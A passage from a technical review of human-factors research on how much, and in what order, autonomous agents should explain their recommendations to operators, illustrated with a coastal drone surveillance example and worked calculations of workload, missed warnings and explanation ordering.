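The two base-defence experiments suggest that more information leads to better decisions, but the US Army's research on route planning produced different results. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants also had to watch for threats and deal with messages from their command.

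Each person saw one of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The shortest only recommended a change of route. The middle version added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the age of the report, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, people who saw the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation. People who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw the reason alone, and did not do reliably better than those who saw only the recommendation. Response times did not differ between the three versions.

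Participants more likely made the extra mistakes because they could not tell what to do with the age of a report than because the message was longer, since the age takes perhaps a second to read. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread, and participants had no information about the alternative route to help them decide. Wright and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity encouraged complacency, meaning that people went along with the agent instead of checking it.

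The coastal display includes the same kind of detail in its perceived input, which lists the wind report as 50 minutes old. An operator cannot easily work out what that means for drone 4. Showing the consequence would be more useful, for instance that a wind 10 knots stronger than reported would force the drone to leave three minutes earlier. That line is longer, but it leaves the operator less to work out.

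In the second experiment, participants could see information about both the current route and the suggested one. Access to the agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The explanation probably added less because people could already compare the routes. How much a level of explanation helps therefore depends on what else the display shows.

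The workload results from the convoy task are less consistent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016) reports that overall NASA-TLX scores fell slightly as participants saw more of the reasoning, although the researchers had expected them to rise. Bhaskara notes that this effect was not significant. Psychophysical measures of workload did not match the overall score, and the individual subscales helped to explain why. Participants were most satisfied with their performance in the middle condition, and the ambiguous information in the longest messages increased effort.

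In an earlier experiment by Wright's team, which Bhaskara also describes, the middle amount of information again worked best. Participants directed a squad of soldiers and a robot from checkpoint to checkpoint while trying to save fuel and battery power. Those who saw the reasoning behind the route ratings spent longer at each checkpoint and used less fuel than those who saw only the ratings. Those who also saw a graph predicting how each choice would affect resources over the whole mission spent no longer than people who saw the reasoning without the graph, but used more fuel.

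Projection helped in the base-defence experiments but hurt in this one. The tasks differ in many ways, so the reason is uncertain, but it may be that the base-defence projections referred to the choice on the screen, whereas people using the graph had to weigh the current leg of the route against the rest of the mission.

### Watching without stepping in

Some operators only monitor an agent and report on what it is doing. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied this task with a simulated ground robot that travels with soldiers. The researchers divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus its projected status and the uncertainty. The researchers predicted that situation awareness and workload would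 rise with each level, but they found no significant difference in either.

We can conclude little about workload from that result because the groups were so small. With 15 people per group and the standard deviation of 18 points assumed in the previous section, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 19 points on the NASA-TLX. That is about three times what the gauge-watching task added in Hardy and Hinkin's experiment.

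A later experiment with the same robot was more sensitive because every participant used every display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included the projection than when it stopped at the reasoning. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. Workload again did not differ between the displays.

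The uncertainty information thus improved decisions about whether to accept a plan but did not improve awareness of what a robot was doing. This makes sense because people can use a warning that the agent is unsure when they have to accept or reject a plan, but have no such decision to make when they are only watching.

### Experiments in which workload rose

Both workload increases in van de Merwe and colleagues' survey are hard to interpret. In one study, people monitoring an autonomous squad member fixated longer on the display when it contained more symbols. Long fixations can mean either strain or useful reading. In the other study, people supervised a simple robot following a track and took over when it strayed. Their NASA-TLX scores rose with transparency, mainly because they reported more physical demand. The researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as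 physical work. That may be right, but the rise could also be a chance difference on one of the six subscales.

The 2018 update of the SAT model summarises an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which operators used an automated classifier to identify targets. A more transparent version showed how accurate its sensors were and how uncertain it was. With this version, operators classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they took longer and reported more workload. Higher workload alone is therefore not a reason to remove a level of explanation.

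In a larger study of driving, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) recruited 340 people online and explained an automated car's behaviour to them at one of three levels, which corresponded to perception, understanding and projection. Reported workload differed between the levels (F(2, 294) = 3.70, p = .026) and was higher at the second level than at the first. The effect was small. The F value implies that the level of explanation accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in workload that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Trust was also highest at the second level, so people again valued the most demanding explanation.

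Combining explanations can increase workload by more than the sum of their separate effects. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people try to understand an agent that had learned to play a strategy game by trial and error. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each possible action, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but the combination also imposed a disproportionately high cognitive load. In some situations, the people who saw both were also the worst at predicting the agent's next move.

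In the terms used here, the maps resemble perceived input and the bars resemble projection. Nothing on the screen connected the two, so participants had to work out how the agent's input led to its projections. That extra work may explain the load, although the experiment did not test this. If that is right, leaving out the reasoning could sometimes increase workload, because operators would have to reconstruct it.

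### Why the results disagree

No single experiment has isolated each of the likely causes, so the only available comparisons are between studies that differ in several ways. Still, the evidence fits some of these causes better than others.

The evidence is mixed on whether text adds work and symbols do not. In the robot-supervision study, the researchers attributed the higher scores to the amount of text. But the squad-member display that lengthened fixations used symbols, and Mercado and colleagues added both text and graphics without a detectable increase in workload.

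*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, though not in monitoring. In the study, 213 people tried to find the right settings for a perfect soft-boiled egg. A program suggested settings using Bayesian optimisation, a method that picks each new trial on the basis of the earlier ones. People saw either no explanation or one presented as a bar chart, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. All three formats helped people succeed, and did so about equally well. However, participants had nothing else to monitor while they read. An operator on the coast takes in a change of colour on the map more easily than a paragraph beside it, so format may still matter there.

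Stronger evidence suggests that it matters where the information appears. In research covered by van de Merwe and colleagues' survey, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, information about what the automation was doing appeared mostly beside the component it was controlling, with some on dedicated displays and in spoken messages. Operators found the task less complex and responded faster when something went wrong. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant, and its activities appeared on separate displays. Workload did not change, but operators detected fewer plant deviations and checked plant systems less often.

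Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays attracted attention and that operators could not keep up with both the plant and the agent. The comparison is confounded because the third experiment also changed the agent, from one that controlled components to one that ran the plant. Still, it shows a danger that a workload questionnaire would not detect. For the coastal display, the evidence favours showing drone 4's remaining time beside its icon rather than in another window.

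Whether operators need the information probably matters too. People who judge proposals must compare them with or without help, and none of the studies of that job in the survey found a change in workload. In the second convoy experiment, participants could compare the routes themselves, and the reasoning helped them little. The squad-member experiments show that people can learn more about an agent without needing that knowledge for any decision. A level of explanation is most likely to make up for the time it takes to read when it replaces work the operator would otherwise do. This account fits more of the results than the others do, but to confirm it, researchers would need to record what operators do when a level is missing, which they have rarely done.

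The effect of expertise is harder to assess. Experienced operators could find an explanation easier to understand because they recognise its terms, or redundant because they already know the answer. The nuclear operators' workload fell or stayed level. In a later experiment, 34 ship's navigators interpreted the decisions of an automatic collision-avoidance system at four levels of transparency. Their situation awareness improved with more transparency, and their mental workload did not increase. But most of the studies with students also found no increase, so these results do not show whether experts and novices differ. A direct test would give both groups the same displays.

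Some of the disagreement comes from how workload was measured. In the convoy experiment, the overall questionnaire score and the psychophysical measures gave different results for the same people. In the egg experiment, explanations lowered mental demand without changing the overall raw NASA-TLX score. Eye tracking does not resolve the disagreement, because van de Merwe and colleagues found one study in which transparency lengthened fixations and another in which it had no significant effect.

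Small samples probably explain part of the remaining differences between results. If adding a level raises workload by 3 points on average, most experiments of this size will show no significant change, a few will show an increase, and one or two might show a reduction. The survey's results roughly fit this pattern, except that they include several reductions. They are also consistent with some displays saving work and others adding it. Larger studies with equivalence tests could distinguish between these explanations.

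### Choosing the levels for a task

The value of an extra level depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's recommendation, Plan A, was wrong 37.5% of the time, and adding the third level raised the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected from 67% to 81%. They therefore rejected about five more per 100 recommendations (37.5 × 0.14 = 5.25). If the agent were wrong only 5% of the time and the improvement stayed the same, the gain would be less than one (5 × 0.14 = 0.7).

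Suppose the third level takes eight seconds to read. For each additional bad plan rejected, the operator spends about two and a half minutes reading at the higher error rate and about 19 minutes at the lower one. Nineteen minutes might be worthwhile if a bad plan could leave the gas platform undefended, and excessive if it wastes a little fuel. This calculation leaves out any harm from not watching the map, and any tendency to stop reading once the agent has been right for a long time. Both would make the third level less valuable, so a designer should treat the estimate as optimistic.

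For most decisions of this kind, the reasoning is the safest level to add to a bare recommendation. It improved decisions in the base-defence experiment and the first convoy experiment, with no clear increase in workload in either. Results for the projection are more mixed. It is worth showing when it bears directly on the operator's choice, as the drone's ten-minute limit does, and the operator can use the uncertainty that comes with it.

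Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' idea of skipping the reasoning when time is short. On the coast, the display would show Plan A, its arrival time and its chance of success, but not the comparison of fuel and wind. The operator would have less to read, but would lose the reasoning, which was the level that most increased acceptance of good plans in the base-defence experiment.

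A designer can test this with four displays: the plans alone, the plans with reasoning, the plans with projection, and the plans with both. Comparing them shows how much each level adds to workload by itself and whether showing both increases workload by more than the sum of the separate increases, as the reinforcement-learning study suggests it might. If the raw mental demand scores averaged 50 for the plans alone, 53 with reasoning, 54 with projection and 63 with both, the separate increases would total 7 points but the combined increase would be 13. The extra 6 points would come from having to deal with both levels at once. Detecting an interaction of that size takes more operators than detecting the separate effects, because the calculation combines the random error of four averages instead of two.

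The planted errors should include mistakes in both the agent's reasoning and its projection. Otherwise the test could favour a level simply because it revealed the only errors the agent made.

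## Letting operators choose which explanations to open

A designer who has built three levels of explanation can either fix the sequence in which they appear for each alert or let the operator open levels on demand and leave all three closed if they choose. Researchers have seldom compared these two approaches. All 17 studies in the survey by van de Merwe and colleagues compared smaller with larger amounts of information, so they cannot show what happens when the operator controls the amount.

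### Sequential and on-demand explanation on the coast

Mor Vered, Piers Howe, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Eduardo Velloso made the direct comparison in a coastal surveillance experiment. They reported the experiment in a short paper in the workshop collection of Madumal and colleagues, and returned to the comparison in their 2020 journal article.

The workshop paper's experiment had 36 student participants, who needed no prior knowledge beyond English. They responded to alerts, each time judging two plans from the planning agent. The researchers made the task complex enough to require the agent's advice. Tabs at the top right of the screen held the levels of explanation. In one version of the experiment, participants opened the tabs they wanted, and in the other they received the levels in a fixed order.

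The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper reports them.

| Measure | On-demand | Sequential | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (%) | 55.00 (26.87) | 50.56 (21.24) | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.46 (12.56) | 64.99 (15.80) | 0.04 |
| Rated usability | 2.23 (1.28) | 2.13 (1.25) | 0.25 |
| Rated trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |

With the on-demand version, participants responded about 15% faster and trusted the agent more. The heading over the response times has a percentage sign, probably a mistake for seconds, but the 15% difference is the same in either unit. Vered and her co-authors also write that participants found the on-demand version much easier to use, but the usability ratings differ by only a tenth of a point, which doesn't support that claim.

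The performance result is very uncertain. If half the students used each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse with on-demand explanation to about 21 points better. The data are therefore consistent with on-demand operators making nearly a quarter fewer correct decisions than sequential ones. The same calculation for response time gives an interval from almost zero to 19, so even the time saving is only just distinguishable from chance.

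In the introduction to the workshop paper, the researchers write that on-demand explanation reduced workload, but none of the four measures they report is a measure of workload or task demand. They had predicted this reduction because operators would not have to read what they did not need, and they may have taken the faster responses as confirmation. Faster responses leave more time for the map, but an operator who rushes through two tabs can be under as much strain as one who pages calmly through all of them. Detecting that strain would require a workload rating or a similar measure.

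The 2018 claim that workload fell does not appear in the abstract of the journal article. Vered and colleagues report there that on-demand explanation increased trust and maintained or sometimes improved performance and usability. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) summarise the article's results as faster decisions, higher trust and similar accuracy. They do not mention a workload result either, so the 2018 claim remains unverified.

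### The time saved and the warnings missed

A fixed order shows every operator every explanation. Vered and her co-authors point out that this gives all operators the same level of knowledge and makes sure that each one sees the information that could change the decision. It would also help at a change of shift on the coast, because the incoming operator would know what the outgoing one had been shown. The drawback is that the sequence has to suit the operator who knows least, so someone who has worked the coast for years has to page through the same fuel figures as a newcomer.

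Letting operators choose which explanations to open suits the different ways people reach decisions. One operator may check the fuel first, while another may start with the arrival time. But choosing also takes some thought, and an operator can skip the one level of explanation that mattered.

An invented example shows how large the two effects can be. Suppose the perceived input takes 6 seconds to read, the reasoning 10 and the projection 14. A sequential review then takes 30 seconds per alert. Operators with an on-demand display spend 3 seconds choosing, and open the three levels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average review time is:

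3 + (0.9 × 6) + (0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × 14) = 18.6 seconds

Operators who choose which explanations to open save 11.4 seconds per alert, or 19 minutes over 100 alerts, but they leave the projection closed 70% of the time. If five of those 100 alerts carry a decisive warning that appears only in the projection, such as drone 4 having to leave before the boat arrives, operators will miss an average of 3.5 of the five unless something prompts them to look. They therefore gain about five and a half minutes for watching the coast per missed warning.

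Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed warning would be. The time saving disappears if choosing takes 14.4 seconds instead of 3, which could happen with a dozen vaguely named tabs. It also disappears for operators who open everything, as a cautious operator could easily do in the first week, because they need 33 seconds and the sequential display needs 30.

Two assumptions in the example favour the sequential display. The first is that operators take in everything they page through, but they may click past the projection without reading it. The second is that operators open the projection no more often when it contains a warning than when it doesn't. If they can tell from the rest of the screen that an alert is tricky, they will miss fewer than 70% of the warnings. Both assumptions can be tested, and Tatasciore and colleagues provide some evidence on each.

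### When operators bother to look

In 1999, writing mostly about expert systems, Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat argued that people call up an explanation when they expect it to be worth the effort of getting and reading it. This tends to happen when the system does something unexpected, when they lack knowledge that the task requires, or when they want to learn.

Tatasciore and colleagues similarly start from the idea that people prefer to make decisions with little mental effort and attend to information according to how valuable they expect it to be for the task. They predicted that operators who choose to open a fuller explanation would read it more thoroughly than those who find it already on the screen, because they must think it valuable. Letting operators choose would then improve decisions as well as reduce reading.

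Two experiments tested the prediction. On each mission, a student had to pick the better of two unmanned vehicles based on how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use. Percentages on the screen showed how much each criterion counted. Symbols on the map marked conditions, such as rain, that would make a vehicle better or worse on one of the criteria. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and it was right on 80% of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

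The sparse display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each consideration. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each one, with bar graphs of how it had calculated the scores and which conditions it had counted. A careful reader could find the Recommender's mistake there, for example by noticing that the rain symbol was missing from a bar. Every student worked with each display and with a free choice between the two, across 150 missions in total.

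In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds before the recommendation appeared, then rated its difficulty. In the free-choice part, they then chose a display. In the second experiment, 88 other students began each free-choice mission with the sparse display and could click for the fuller one at any time.

Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. These rates are low considering that the display appeared at once and did not clutter the screen. The researchers designed it this way because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask for more. Operators of a real console, where a panel may take time to load or cover part of the map, could well open it less often. However, Tatasciore and colleagues give a rate of 68% for the on-demand participants in the study by Vered and colleagues. The tasks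 and displays differed between the studies in several ways, so a designer can't treat either study's rates as normal.

The students tended to choose the fuller display for missions they found harder. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. The missions on which they chose the fuller one had an average rating of 5.54 out of 10, against 3.86 for the others. In the second experiment, 63% of those who ever opened the fuller display said afterwards that they had based their choice on difficulty.

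The stakes hardly affected which display the students chose. In the first experiment, the researchers labelled some missions high-risk, and a wrong choice on those cost students more of their cash bonus. Students chose the fuller display on 40% of the high-risk missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant. Losing a little bonus money is a mild risk compared with losing a gas platform, although the researchers note that the same method had made people check advice more carefully in earlier work. If operators on the coast behaved like the students, they might read the full explanation of a confusing alert over a fishing boat but skip the explanation of a simple-looking alert at the platform.

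The averages also conceal large differences between people:

| Use of the fuller display when free to choose | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 of 73 (16%) | 21 of 88 (24%) |
| On some missions | 57 of 73 (78%) | 55 of 88 (63%) |
| On every mission | 4 of 73 (5%) | 12 of 88 (14%) |

The opening rate of 0.3 in the earlier example can likewise mean that every operator opens the projection on three alerts in ten, or that three operators in ten always open it and the other seven never do. The average number of missed warnings is the same in both cases, but in the second, seven in ten operators miss every warning of that kind, and a designer who looks only at the average will not notice them. Logging which tabs each operator opens would show the difference within a few shifts.

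The effort account also points to a problem that training would not fully solve. Operators look when something seems odd or difficult, but the sign of trouble may be inside the explanation they have not opened. A student in these experiments could judge from the map and the percentages that a mission was hard, but not whether the Recommender had failed to account for the rain. An easy mission with a faulty recommendation gave the student little reason to check. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may also misjudge how difficult a mission is for them, and so leave the explanation closed when they need it.

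### The work of choosing

Tatasciore and colleagues expected free choice to raise workload because deciding whether to open an explanation also takes mental capacity. In the first experiment, NASA-TLX workload scores were higher after the free-choice missions than after the others (F(1, 71) = 6.02, p = .02), a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions.

The design rules out some simple explanations for the extra work. Students whose display was set for them still had to confirm it on every mission, so they had a screen to deal with too. The free-choice part was also half as long, with 50 missions instead of 100, which should have made it less tiring, if anything. The decision itself is therefore a likely source of the extra work. However, the other 100 missions switched unpredictably between the sparse and the fuller display, and students rated them together, so the experiment can't show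 whether choosing was more work than using the fuller display throughout.

In the second experiment, participants used the three displays in separate blocks and rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission. The ratings did not differ significantly between displays, but the result was on the threshold (p = .050), so choosing which explanations to open may still have added some work.

Tatasciore and colleagues think the difference between the experiments may come from how they measured workload. It could also come from how students made the choice. In the first experiment, students had to answer a question about the display on every mission, before they had seen any recommendation. In the second, they could ignore the button and so avoid making a decision. Nobody has tested this possibility separately, but it gives designers a reason to put explanations behind a button that operators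 can ignore, rather than asking with each alert whether they want one.

### Choice compared with showing everything

Contrary to the prediction, students who could choose were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones than students who had either display all the time. This was true in both experiments. They were not reliably faster or slower either. Students tended to open the fuller display on harder missions, so comparing those missions with the others could not show whether opening it helped.

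In both experiments, students who always had the fuller display caught no more of the Recommender's mistakes. This bears on the main argument for a fixed order, because it suggests that exposure to decisive information is not enough. In the first experiment, these students accepted 92% of the Recommender's good recommendations, compared with 88% for the sparse display and 91% with free choice, but they also leaned further towards agreeing with it in general. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their own experiments with this task, the fuller display made decisions more accurate and faster and lowered perceived workload, but the gain in accuracy came from accepting good advice.

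In the base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, a fuller display greatly increased correct rejections. This may be because Mercado's participants could rely on the supporting information, whereas the students had to find an error in the explanation by checking its bars against the map. Seeing a level of explanation probably protects operators much more when it states the reason for doubt than when they have to check it for errors. For example, a sequential display can make an operator page past a faulty fuel calculation, but it can't ensure that the operator redoes the calculation.

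A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology on a different kind of supervision also found no advantage in choice. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) divided 40 people into two equal groups. One group always saw the robot's visual explanations, and the other saw them only on request. In questionnaires, the groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot's abilities and morals or in their satisfaction with the explanations. However, with only 20 people in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Negrilă also recorded how often people disagreed with the robot, but the listed measures do not include workload.

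Together, the three pieces of research suggest that the benefit in the coastal study may have come from removing compulsory paging rather than from giving operators control. On-demand explanation saved time and raised trust compared with paging through levels in a fixed order, but it did neither reliably compared with a display that already showed everything. (In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, trust was higher with free choice than with the sparse display, but not higher than with the fuller one.) If the benefit did come from removing the paging, a designer could get much of it by putting all three levels on one screen and letting operators choose which to read.

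The comparison is loose because the tasks, content and participants all differed. Showing everything also takes up space that the operator on the coast needs for the map. In the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, missions came one at a time and lasted at most 30 seconds. The students had nothing else to watch, so they had no other use for any time they saved by leaving an explanation closed. An operator who is also tracking a second boat might benefit a good deal from that time, but neither experiment could measure this.

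### Keeping the choice without losing the warning

Operators who choose which explanations to open may leave a warning unopened. The obvious remedy is to notify them when an explanation is ready. AIM, the research system for supervising many vehicles, does this when its tracking software detects a change in the state of the system. The operator can attend to other events before opening the explanation.

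Suppose the agent in the invented example marks the projection tab for ten of every 100 alerts, and these ten are all five real warnings and five false alarms. Operators open the projection on 95% of the marked alerts and otherwise behave as before. A marked alert then takes 27.7 seconds on average, and the average over all alerts rises to 19.5 seconds.

| Display | Average review time per alert | Warnings missed, out of 5 |
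|---|---|---|
| Sequential, with every level read | 30.0 seconds | 0 |
| On-demand | 18.6 seconds | 3.5 |
| On-demand with markers | 19.5 seconds | 0.25 |

The markers prevent most of the misses and add less than one second per alert, but they work only while they are rare. If the agent marked half of all alerts, the average time per alert would rise to about 23 seconds, assuming operators still opened the explanations for 95% of the marked ones. They probably would not, because after enough false alarms they would start to ignore the markers.

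A more basic limit of markers is that an agent can mark only the problems it has detected. It can mark that drone 4 must leave after ten minutes, but not that it has misidentified the supply vessel as an unidentified boat, just as the Recommender could not mark the rain it had overlooked. Simple checks that do not rely on the agent's judgement can catch some of the problems it misses. For example, the display could mark the perceived input whenever a weather report is more than half an hour old or two sensors disagree about a vessel.

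A short, decisive fact may not need a tab. The ten-minute limit on drone 4 fits in one line beside the recommendation, where the operator will see it without opening anything. In this mixed display, the designer fixes the few facts that everyone must see, and operators choose the rest. It should keep most of the time saving as long as the fixed part stays short. However, each team that owns a piece of the system will want to add a fact to the fixed part, and after a few additions the operator will again have to read a sequence.

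Vered and her co-authors expected that letting operators ask the agent specific questions would work even better than tabs. Language models now make this practical. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose explanations that hold a dialogue and adapt to the person, based partly on interviews with nursing staff in German home care, who also work under time pressure. They illustrate their principles with screen mock-ups, which cannot show how such a dialogue affects workload. A question such as "How long can drone 4 stay?" could replace 30 seconds of reading with one line. But the operator has to think of the question, type or speak it, and judge whether the answer is right. Operators are also more likely to overlook problems than with tabs, because someone who does not suspect a fuel problem will not ask about fuel.

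### Separating choice from reading less

An experiment that only compares sequential with on-demand explanation changes two things at once, because on-demand operators both make choices and read less. To separate these effects, a researcher can pair each on-demand operator with a partner who handles the same alerts and sees the levels that operator opened, in the same order, without having to choose. If the on-demand operator reports more workload than the partner, the work of choosing is the likely cause. Comparing the partner with someone on the sequential display shows the effect of reading less.

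The pairing is imperfect because the two operators may have different questions. The first may have opened the fuel figures to answer a question about fuel while the partner was wondering about the wind. Some of the partner's workload would then come from getting the wrong information, which would make choosing look easier than it is. Adding a group that sees all the levels at once would help show how much of any advantage over the sequential display comes from not having to page.

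A log that starts when a tab opens leaves out the time spent choosing. In the example, this would give an average review time of 15.6 seconds instead of 18.6. Including some warnings in the level that operators open least would also help, because a test with warnings only in the perceived input would make letting operators choose look almost risk-free.

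## Putting the parts of an explanation in order

A sequential display has to put its levels in some order, and operators who open levels on demand still read the facts inside each one from top to bottom. The order could affect workload because people start interpreting one fact before they reach the next. Most research on this question concerns robots that explain their plans, and much of it comes from one group at Arizona State University.

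### The facts that make a plan sensible

Suppose the agent on the coast sends a drone to the gas platform by a western route that takes 16 minutes. The operator believes that a northern route, which takes 10 minutes, and a southern route, which takes 12, are also open. The operator expects the drone to fly north, so the western route looks like a mistake. But the agent knows that the northern and southern routes are closed.

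Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call the process of removing such a mismatch model reconciliation. A model in this sense describes the current situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. The agent plans with one model and the operator judges the plan with another. An explanation is a set of changes to the operator's model. The changes must agree with the agent's model, and they must shrink this gap:

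gap = cost of the agent's plan − cost of the best plan

Both times come from the operator's model. At first the gap is 16 − 10 = 6 minutes. It falls to 16 − 12 = 4 when the operator learns that north is closed, and to zero when the operator also learns that south is closed. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it reduces the gap to zero, and minimally complete if no smaller set of facts would do so. The minimally complete explanation here needs both facts, because an operator who knew only one would still believe a quicker route was open.

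The missing fact can also concern how an action works. Fetch, a robot in one of their examples, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this. Telling that person that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in is enough to make its plan the best one in their model.

The shortest explanation can be invalidated by something the operator learns later. Suppose the operator also believes that an eastern route is open and takes 18 minutes, when it is closed, and doesn't know that a headwind has lengthened the western route to 20. The minimally complete explanation mentions neither fact. If the operator then hears about the headwind, the eastern route seems quicker and the plan looks wrong again. Including the closure in the explanation prevents this. Chakraborti and colleagues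 call an explanation monotonic if no further true fact can invalidate it. Hearing one more fact now may take a busy operator less effort than a second round of questions later.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up under the same title, studied how people explain plans themselves. Twenty-two people played a robot in a search-and-rescue scenario, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map, which showed rubble in the wrong places. Twelve participants only had to show that the plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between their map and the teammate's. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently trim an explanation when they have a reason to, but these participants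 had no time limit, and the first group saw no need to trim theirs.

Explanations of the same length can differ in usefulness. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that people value some model changes more than others, even when the theory treats those changes as equivalent.

The original method also makes the demanding assumptions that the agent knows the operator's model and that the operator can plan as well as the agent. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a later method produces explanations that work for several possible user models, which helps when the agent is unsure what the operator believes. The same paper questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities such as fuel with discrete choices such as routes, no algorithm can find the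 optimal plan in every case. On the coast, it would be more practical to show that the western route is better than the one the operator had in mind.

Sometimes the agent needs correcting, as when the operator knows that the unidentified boat is the platform's supply vessel. In a proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the person and the robot can correct each other. An exchange starts when the person interrupts or when the robot detects that the person is not behaving as it predicted. The proposal includes a plan for an experiment but no results.

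### Estimating the effort of each fact

Chakraborti and colleagues treated the facts in an explanation as an unordered set. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, added an order by assuming that after each fact, people revise the plan they expect. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, developed the method and tested it with people.

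The operator starts with a model M₀. The first fact changes it to M₁, the second changes M₁ to M₂, and so on. Each step has an estimated effort, written ρ. A progressive explanation is a complete explanation with its facts in the order that minimises the total:

ρ(M₀, M₁) + ρ(M₁, M₂) + … + ρ(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ)

Everything then depends on how to estimate the effort. One option is to count how much of the expected plan changes, using what Zakershahrak and colleagues call action distance:

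action distance = 1 − (actions in both plans / actions in either plan)

If the three routes share no actions, each switch between them has a distance of 1. If each route has four actions and any two routes share only take-off and landing, the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Zhang and Zakershahrak also considered the change in the plan's cost and the square of that change. The table applies three of these measures to the drone's route, assuming that the routes share no actions.

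| Order of the facts | Route the operator expects | Total action distance | Total change in minutes | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North closed, then south closed | North, then south, then west | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| South closed, then north closed | North, still north, then west | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 36 = 36 |

If effort comes from changing the plan, the agent should mention the south first, so that the operator changes plans only once. If it comes from the change in flight time, the order makes no difference. If it grows with the square of that change, big jumps count for more, so the agent should mention the north first. The easiest order to follow therefore depends on the measure of effort, and choosing between the measures requires evidence from people.

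The search can also be slow. Zhang and Zakershahrak compared progressive explanations with the shortest ones on two planning problems about a planetary rover, running each problem ten times. In 14 of the 20 runs, the shortest explanation had as low a total squared change as the progressive one. The progressive explanations took an average of 160 seconds to compute on the first problem and 183 on the second, compared with 34 and 32 for the shortest. In a further test with more facts missing from the person's model, one search took over 22 minutes, longer than the boat would take to reach the platform.

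Most of that time goes to searching for the facts and their order together. A designer can avoid much of it by choosing the facts first and then ordering them, since three facts have only six possible orders and seven have only 5,040. The resulting explanation might not have the lowest possible total, but the operator would get it in time.

### Learning the order from people

Zakershahrak and colleagues did not choose one measure in advance. They estimated ρ as a weighted sum of six features:

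ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + θ₂ψ₂(M, M′) + … + θ₆ψ₆(M, M′)

Each ψ is a feature of the step from one model to the next, and each θ is its weight. Two of the six features are the action distance and the squared change in cost. The other four describe where the place in the new fact lies relative to the places already mentioned.

To find the weights, the researchers collected explanations from people and used inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. It assumes that people choose an order with this probability:

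P(order) = exp(total ρ for that order) / sum of exp(total ρ) over all possible orders

The algorithm adjusts the weights until the orders that people actually gave are as probable as possible.

Zakershahrak and colleagues use ρ inconsistently. They define it as effort, which a good order should minimise, but in the learning step they treat it as a reward. Orders with a higher total ρ are therefore more probable, and they select the order with the highest total. Defining the reward as minus the effort would remove the inconsistency.

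In the route example, suppose action distance is the only feature and has a weight of 1. Mentioning the north first then has a total of 2 and mentioning the south first has a total of 1, so the formula predicts that e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, of people will start with the north. If 73% started with the south instead, the algorithm would learn a weight of −1. The weight is therefore positive if people tended to choose orders with more changes of plan and negative if they tended to choose orders with fewer.

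The weight that Zakershahrak and colleagues learned for action distance was 1.00, the largest of the six. The position features had weights between 0.75 and 0.87, and the squared change in cost had a weight of −0.02. Leaving position aside, the totals for the drone's route are:

- North first: (1.00 × 2) − (0.02 × 20) = 1.60
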